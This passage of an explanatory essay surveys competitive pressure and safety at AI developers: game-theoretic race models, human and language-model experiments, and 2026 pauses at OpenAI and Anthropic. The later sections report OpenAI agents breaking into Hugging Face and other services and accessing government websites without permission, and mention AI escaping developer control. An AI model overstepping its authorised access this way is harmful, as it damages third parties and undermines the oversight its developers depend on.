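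The evaluators have one advantage over American bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential. METR publishes its conclusions, so customers, lawmakers and rival companies can react to them. Regulators also don't always use their legal powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but it never used its most severe powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

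Bank supervision also began partly by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their shared clearing house examine them and expel those that failed. Similarly, an AI developer could sign a contract that lets an outsider halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the outsider to be funded from a pool that all the companies pay into. They concede that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they expect that the arrangement will eventually need a law.

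### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that companies publish answers to three questions: who inside can say no, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer should include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its stop mechanism should say so. Before every consequential decision, the company would also record in writing the evidence, the objections and the person responsible. Publishing this need not slow a company down or reveal its methods.

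Anthropic could already partly answer the question of who can stop a decision, because its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, identifies two posts with the power to decide. It could add the officer's name and the number of decisions it has changed after an objection. Its leaders chose to pause general releases in November, so the pause doesn't show that anyone else could stop them.

For the third question, companies would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model four months after it is built, but takes until seven months after the fourth is built to finish reviewing that one. By then the company has built two more models without knowing the results of the fourth review. Readers could use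 these figures to spot a growing backlog, but not to judge the quality of the reviews.

Names and records can easily become formalities. A company could report that it changed 30 of 100 decisions after objections, when 29 of the changes only affected a document's wording. It could also write down objections after the decision to make it look as if it had listened. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise these dangers, and warn that if a record can't lead to any consequence, the name on it is "decoration". They also accept that personal blame can distort decisions, as when surgeons protect their success rates by refusing the sickest patients. An AI executive might protect their reputation by copying competitors, since that is easy to defend afterwards. Three of the four researchers work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

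Testing whether a company can stop its work gives evidence that is harder to fake than a name or a number. An outside observer could plant a realistic warning without telling the staff, then measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to halt the work and whether that person did so. A company could still prepare for drills and ignore real alarms, but a surprise test would have a good chance of exposing the kind of delay that occurred at OpenAI between May and July. It would reveal less about whether an executive would stop a profitable model with a rival close behind, because the company gives up almost nothing in a drill.

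## When a race makes developers less careful

A company with a rival close behind may skip a precaution even though nobody in the company wants a disaster. The popular explanation, as the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums it up, is that "if we don't build it, then they will". Economists and political scientists have turned this idea into mathematical models, which make its assumptions easier to examine. The argument has five premises:

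1. Care costs speed, because staff, computers and months spent on safety can't also go into making a model more capable.
2. Speed raises the chance of being first.
3. Being first pays much more than being second.
4. A disaster harms everyone, including developers that did nothing to cause it.
5. Nobody can enforce restraint.

If all five are true, a developer that takes more care is less likely to win and is still exposed to its rivals' carelessness. Each developer then has a reason to take less care than it would like every developer to take.

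Some of the premises are only partly true. Precautions that also improve the product, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, may slow development little or not at all. It is also debatable whether being first brings much larger rewards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons it might: an early leader collects data from its users, can use its own best model to help build the next one, and gains customers who find it hard to switch. The paper also cites economists who think the advantage from user data may be weak in some markets. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, and a lead of a few months has not yet shut out a strong rival. But a lead could be worth far more once models do most AI research.

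### Races and ordinary competition

Competition often makes companies more careful. If a company rushes out accounting software that miscalculates its customers' taxes, the customers will complain, sue and move to a competitor. The careless company suffers most of the damage, and its more careful rivals gain customers.

In a race, a careful developer gains nothing from a rival's disaster because the disaster harms the careful developer too. A pathogen made with one company's model would infect the staff and customers of all the others. The same developer can therefore face ordinary competition over one risk and a race over another. It has good commercial reasons to stop its model from leaking customers' files, but much weaker ones to prevent a harm that would fall mostly on strangers.

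Even a company with no rivals can be careless if other people bear part of the harm it causes, and Choi and colleagues work out how much liability would correct this. The firm also receives only part of the benefit it creates, since customers usually value a product at more than its price. Its decisions match the public interest if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the customers' benefit for each dollar of profit. If customers gain a dollar for every dollar the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm.

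### The simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the first powerful AI. The winner's *s* is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

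A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the follower. Or it can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. The follower will undercut the leader if

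*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.4 and still be sure of winning, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would prefer that to letting the leader win, which is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

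Suppose complete safety takes 20 months longer than no safety. A lead of 0.2 is then four months. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would need to be ten months ahead to be completely safe.

The leader wins in this model, so any disaster comes from the more capable team. The threat from the follower is enough to make the leader take less care. The follower must be ready to take even less, with a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 0.5 and zero when enmity is 1. Human players also became less careful when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

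Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with corner-cutting. With a maximum of 1.5 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
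| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Development is safest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would win it, whereas teams that know they are nearly tied can. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, since a strong team will probably win without them.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make a disaster less likely if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat four others.

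### Luck and knowledge of rivals

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest in which luck also matters, which weakens the premise that speed makes a developer first. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. If *m* measures decisiveness, a team whose score is ahead by *x* wins with probability

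1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *x*)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to change who wins. The AI race could be more or less decisive, depending on what drives progress. If progress comes mainly from using more chips in familiar ways, the race is fairly decisive, because the developer with the most chips has a good chance of winning. If it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a small lead today may not matter much.

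Luck also affects whether it's dangerous for teams to know how their rivals are doing. Two teams that compare their progress may find that they are close together and start cutting corners, or that they are far apart, in which case the leader can relax and the follower has little reason to gamble. In a very decisive race, where luck matters little, the danger from close pairs outweighs the calming effect of a wide gap, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, the calming effect can be stronger, so that sharing this information makes the race safer than if each team knew only its own capability.

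They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This seems right for AI, because a developer that comes second still has a very capable model. Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.8, the follower's is 0.2, and the two count equally. Overall safety is then 0.5 instead of 0.8. The leader's own care also does less to raise overall safety, since half of the result depends on the follower, so the leader has a reason to reduce its safety level too.

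### The number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects the trade-off between safety and speed. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computers and researchers, between safety and reaching artificial general intelligence first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and less into safety. The AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

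They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the firms keep racing even though the risk has become so high that the expected value of succeeding is negative. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from building the AI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it "may as well participate".

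An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Five equal firms are racing, and whichever wins has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $20 billion. A safe victory earns the winner $10 billion. A firm that was certain to win would expect to lose $2 billion (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so it would prefer that nobody built the AI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on with the same risk expects to lose $8 billion. If it stays in, with a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects to lose $6.8 billion. Each firm therefore stays in, even though all of them would be better off if the race had never begun.

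This could explain why the head of an AI company might both warn about catastrophe and spend billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita also points out that such a company has a selfish reason to want regulation, since rules that bind everyone would free it from the pressure to keep up. The example depends heavily on the risk staying at 40% after one firm leaves. If one firm's departure let the other four be much more careful, leaving could be the better choice.

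Giving each firm more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, each firm may spend part of the extra resources on safety and lower the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.

### Releasing early or letting someone else go first

Choi and colleagues study when two firms, each with a new AI system that may be unsafe, choose to release it. Each firm can release its system now, or test it first and release it in the next period if no fault appears. A firm that releases an unsafe system incurs a liability but can withdraw the system to stop further harm. A firm that releases a safe system before its rival keeps more than half of the market later.

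Suppose that a safe system earns $10 billion in each period for the market as a whole. There is a 40% chance that both systems have the same hidden fault, and the firms that release a faulty system pay $20 billion between them. Taken alone, an early release loses money: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 is a loss of $2 billion. Testing would certainly reveal the fault. These figures are invented, but putting them into the model gives the following expected earnings over both periods:

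| What happens | The early firm keeps 90% of the market | The early firm keeps 80% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | $3.0 billion each | $3.0 billion each |
| One firm releases early | $3.4 billion for it, $0.6 billion for the other | $2.8 billion for it, $1.2 billion for the other |
| Both firms release early | $2.0 billion each | $2.0 billion each |

If going first secures 90% of the market, a firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release early and earn $1 billion less than if both had waited, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The public faces a 40% chance of a harm that testing would have prevented.

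If going first secures only 80%, a firm that expects its rival to wait will prefer to wait too, because $3.0 billion is more than $2.8 billion. But a firm that expects its rival to release early will also release early, because $2.0 billion is more than $1.2 billion. Either outcome can be stable. Choi and colleagues call the worse one, in which both firms release early, a race driven by the "fear of missing out". It should be easier to prevent than a prisoner's dilemma, since neither firm wants to break an agreement to wait as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

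Similar technology makes the race worse. If the faults in the example were independent, each firm would have some chance of being the only one with a safe product. If its rival waited, a firm would then expect $4.2 billion from waiting too and about $3.6 billion from going first, even with 90% of the market at stake. Leading models rely on similar methods, so independent faults are probably the less realistic assumption.

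Competition can also cause delay. If tests reveal little and two firms' systems are similar, each firm may learn most about whether its own system is safe by watching the other release first. Each then hopes the other will go first, and the two may release less, or later, than would be best for their combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of a fault rises, the industry can move from racing to waiting, and then to a point where neither firm would release early even if they decided together.

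Waiting for a rival to make a mistake makes sense only if the mistake is survivable. In the model, a firm can end the harm by withdrawing the faulty system. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not an AI system that has escaped its developer's control or one whose published weights anyone can copy.

### When two selfish firms slow down unaided

Amodei's call for slower progress was a call for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances across developers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would limit their pace without a government. Their model still assumes that nobody can enforce restraint, but each firm can watch the other and respond. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot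 respond to what the others do.

At each moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level this knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* as its own capability increases and falls at a lower rate *β* as its rival's capability increases.

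The results are easiest to follow if the risk is a constant rate, *λ*, whenever capability is above the line. Take two firms that are level and exactly on it. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*, but they run the risk *λ*. If both advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g* × (*α* − *β*), but they run no risk. They do better by pacing if

*λ* > (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*),

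which means that the risk they avoid is greater than the growth they give up.

A firm whose rival will race whatever happens needs a stronger reason to slow down, because it loses growth from its own capability without getting its rival to slow down too. A leader on the line will still hold back for a while if *λ* > (1 − *g*) × *α*.

These two thresholds divide the possibilities into three:

- below the lower threshold, two level firms will not pace forever;
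- between the thresholds, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other;
- above the upper threshold, pacing can last, but racing in all circumstances cannot.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half. If time is measured in years and the risk is constant, the lower threshold is a 39% chance of disaster in a year of racing, and the upper one is 63%. Two firms could therefore race knowing that they had a 30% chance of disaster each year. The thresholds are this high partly because the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about some of the harm to the public.

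Faster progress in safety also lowers the thresholds. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to about 10% and 18% a year, because a firm gives up very little speed by pacing itself. If the danger grows as capability rises further above the line, patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to risks later in the race.

Between the thresholds, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever in response. The threat works only if a firm can see what its rival is doing. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up a lead before the other reacts. With *g* at one half and a delay of six months, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months' progress at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the delay is long enough, pacing breaks down in much of this middle range. They suggest that embedded evaluators who report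 on unreleased models could help by shortening the delay.

Firms whose models are already far more capable than safety knowledge can handle may keep racing, even when the risk is at a level where they could have paced themselves from the start. A pause doesn't make them safe immediately, because their existing models stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up. If that would take too long, each firm prefers to make money while it can. If firms delay pacing themselves, it could therefore become impossible without outside enforcement.

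### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Developers could hurry for reasons other than beating a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest to be first from two other motives, impatience for future profits and indifference to harm that falls on other companies. In its model, three companies progress from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations.

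Gan measures haste by how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. The unit is cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A racing company demands a reduction of about 8.3 hundredths, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 from impatience, at a discount rate of 3% a year;
- 0.50 from harm that the company's speed does to the two others, which it ignores;
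- 7.5 from the contest, since a month's delay makes it less likely to win.

If the three companies jointly chose one pace to maximize their combined value, impatience would be their only reason to hurry. They would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25, about one thirty-third of what they would require when racing.

The figure of 7.5, which makes the contest look overwhelmingly important here, comes from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable. Impatience and indifference to others' losses could not explain such a high share, so Gan made the contest strong enough to account for the rest. At that strength, a company a year ahead has 2.5 times the odds of winning against any one rival.

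Removing one cause at a time gives a better idea of how they work together:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest remains, but each company counts all the harm its own speed does to the three | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| There is no contest, but each company ignores the harm to the others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
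| All follow one common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common pace lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, both by removing the contest for the prize and by making the companies count the harm to each other. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. If the companies already count the harm to each other, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the harm has less reason to resist racing for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

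The contest accounts for a smaller share if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share is 69% or 20%, depending on the order in which the two causes are counted. The average is 44%, so indifference to harm done to others is on average the larger cause. The calculation leaves out public losses, so even the common pace is the best one for the companies, not necessarily for the public.

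Gan also finds that adding companies makes each one hurry more. Under the same assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. This assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the existing ones may put less into capability, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

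One company's restraint achieves fairly little. If it adopts the common pace alone, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what it would be if all three companies adopted the pace.

Complete openness would slow the companies to the common pace without any rule requiring it. If every company published each discovery about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all of them equally. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this, because companies can delay it, keep some research private, and lose discoveries to foreign competitors.

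### Where the models agree and conflict

In all the models, a larger reward for being first makes developers less careful, and a race can leave the developers themselves worse off. The result also depends on more than the number of companies or how worried their managers are. For example, two closely matched companies that are hostile to each other may take less care than five that have little to gain from winning.

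Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether greater danger makes companies slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that it does. In their model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least for a time, and its rival may slow down in response. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it doesn't, because the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each company's decision. Suppose a rival will build a dangerous system whatever a company does, and the chance of disaster is 20% whoever builds it. The company then faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it races or stops, so its decision is the same whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

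Both can be right about different situations. A developer with a long lead controls how soon the most dangerous models appear, so it has good reason to wait if it fears disaster. A developer level with several others has much less control, unless they will follow its example. Danger also deters a company more if the company bears part of the loss it causes. In Choi and colleagues' model, the firm that releases a faulty system pays a liability that its more patient rival avoids.

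The models also differ on what happens when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to more safety, since they then have less need to rush. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that takes too much care loses to a less careful follower. In Gan's model, companies can respond either way to a small amount of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would keep if they lost. A promise of restraint is therefore most useful when rivals are rushing mainly because they fear falling behind, and least useful when they see a chance to take the lead.

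The effect of adding a company depends on where it gets its resources. If it takes staff and chips from the others, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, total resources stay the same but more of them go towards speed. If it brings its own, as in Gan's model, total research can also grow. Fudenberg and Koh, and Choi and colleagues, study only two firms, so their results don't show whether three would find it harder to wait than two.

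Findings on openness are the hardest to reconcile, partly because the word covers different things. In Gan's model, companies share their discoveries, which removes the lead. Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues study teams that learn only who is ahead, and find that in a decisive race this can make close rivals reckless. Fudenberg and Koh also have firms learn about each other's progress, but find that it helps, because a firm that sees its rival speeding up has time to respond. Reports on unreleased models are therefore probably most useful while developers still have many decisions to make. If two developers were level and one step from a decisive lead, the same reports could lead both to skip their last safety tests.

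## What the evidence shows about competition and care

In the race models, a developer takes less care as its rivals come closer. The ideal test would have the same company make the same decision twice, once with a rival two years behind and once with a rival level with it, and compare how long it tested each time. Nobody can do this with a real developer, so researchers either have volunteers play a game, which controls the conditions but doesn't involve a real company, or study what companies actually did, where many things besides competition change at once.

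Apparent effects of competition can have other causes. A company with no rivals may still hurry because it wants revenue, and automation can shorten testing without making it worse. A company that holds a model back may not have enough chips to run it, or may be trying to please a government.

### People playing at being companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online to run competing companies in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth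 £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Players also earned a little in each round. Two safe players got 1 unit each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rules give these expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length:

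| What the players always do | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One plays safe, the other unsafe | 5.4 and 109.4 | 5.4 and 48.6 | 5.4 and 12.2 |
| Both play unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |

With a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so they have no reason to play safe. With the higher maximums, both lose heavily by racing. But a single unsafe move is still tempting, because against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine wins the whole prize instead of half, and the risk is only 10% even with the 90% maximum.

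After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, compared with 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Players' willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

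The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. Being behind had a weaker effect, and only in some situations. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, so a player with a 50% chance of choosing it when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, being behind was instead estimated to lower the odds. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, barely reached statistical significance and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

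The experiment is fairly good evidence that people act recklessly when their rivals do. It can't show that competition makes people less careful, because the level of competition didn't vary. Every player had one rival and competed for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han also made a setback harm only the player who suffered it, whereas the race models are mainly about disasters that harm everyone.

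### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 the two researchers and a larger team published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the same game. The models' share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move 33% of the time.

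These differences are very weak evidence about the companies that made the models, or about companies in general. The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, the rate of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races among three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading, which looked like a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it chose the unsafe move more often when leading than when last.

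Some of the models also probably could not follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Even a model that understood the game perfectly would have no investors, staff or customers to consider. The researchers caution that the game leaves out regulation, communication between companies, and harm to the public.

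### Less time to test

The best-known evidence of declining care at a real company is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, for which the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but only days to examine o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

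Better tools could explain some of the difference, since software can now run tests in an afternoon that once took people weeks. But they don't explain why testers complained of fewer resources and less thorough work. Some dangers also take time to find. Windows Central reported that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

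Rivalry is harder to separate from the ordinary wish to sell a product. OpenAI had fewer close competitors in early 2023 than in 2025, so the timing fits the race models. But its business was also much bigger by 2025, and a company with many paying customers has reasons to release quickly whatever its rivals do. The sources blamed competition, but they were anonymous, and testers may not know why managers set a deadline. Similarly, a source said OpenAI had planned GPT-4o's 2024 launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, which is good evidence of haste but doesn't show what caused it.

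### How often developers release models

Release dates are easier to check than testing times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used benchmark results to estimate how often eight leading developers released better models. The median interval between these releases ranged from about 2.6 to 4.75 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the fastest. At the 2.6-month pace, a developer that tested every model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have two or three models in testing at once.

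*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found signs that developers time their releases in response to one another. Eight of the 30 frontier versions in its sample were Anthropic's, and the median one came out a week after a rival's. This is only modest evidence of a response, because some of the closeness could be coincidence. If four rivals each released five models a year at random times, a company that ignored them would still have a median gap of less than two weeks between a rival's release and its own.

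Nobody can build a frontier model in a week, so a company that responds this quickly must have had one nearly ready. It may have skipped the last tests because of its rival, or it may have finished testing and been waiting for a good moment to release. Frequent releases aren't necessarily careless. Smaller steps can be easier to test, and the same paper's economic model suggests that rivals release less often than would be best for society. But that analysis is about the benefits to customers, so it doesn't settle how much testing a dangerous AI model needs.

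Some developers have released models before publishing their safety reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, until April. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the model. The company may still have finished the tests before the release, even if it hadn't finished the report.

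### What executives and staff have said

Executives often say that competition affects safety, but they seldom blame it for a particular decision they made. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that a commercial "race to the bottom is very real", while presenting Anthropic as having repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

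In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and its explanation rested largely on what competitors might do. This is still the clearest admission that competition weakened a safety promise, but it doesn't show that competition caused the release of a particular unsafe model.

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and reported that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. These fears are predictions, and they may not be about competition, since a monopolist could also put profit first. Calls to slow down are also hard to interpret. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in early September. That same weekend, OpenAI explained how it was using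 AI to speed up its research. A company caught in a race might do both, but so might one that wanted credit for caution without slowing down.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare, and Willison (2026) found this reason convincing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

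*The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued on the same day that the real constraint was hardware, because Anthropic couldn't afford to run the model for everyone. A shortage may well have made the decision easier. But a company that was only short of chips could have charged a high price and sold to anyone who would pay. Anthropic instead chose partners who could use the model to repair software. Safety explains that choice better, although working with Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase was presumably good for business too.

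The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. The dates are consistent with two explanations, that Anthropic had finished its safeguards by then or that it wanted a widely available product to show investors.

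Mythos Preview is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because Anthropic was ahead in hacking ability and Z.AI's open-weight model didn't match it for another five months. In most of the models of AI races, a developer with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI delayed training more than once after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed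 to run the models it covered.

The break-in explains this pause much better than a shortage of chips does, since OpenAI spent scarce computing power on monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had hacked four other, unnamed services, so OpenAI had to worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as its own safety. On August 7, OpenAI had also concluded that its Astra models might be at its "Critical" level for hacking, and it had promised in its framework to apply stronger controls during development at that level.

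The evidence from September is more mixed. Altman talked to staff about a pause coordinated with rivals while heavy use of Astra was straining OpenAI's computers. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission.

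On September 28 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour. This reason is specific and plausible. But the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI was short of computing power, so it had less to gain from a new model. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by delaying than it would have by holding back its only frontier model.

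### Anthropic's delay before training

Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to reconcile with the race models. In a passage from his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. This was separate from Anthropic's pause in general releases, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats it as a delay to a release. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring.

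Delaying pre-training is unusually damaging to a developer because it can push back everything that follows. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had no comfortable lead this time, and it said that no security incident had prompted its decision to delay. The decision is evidence that close competition does not always make developers hurry.

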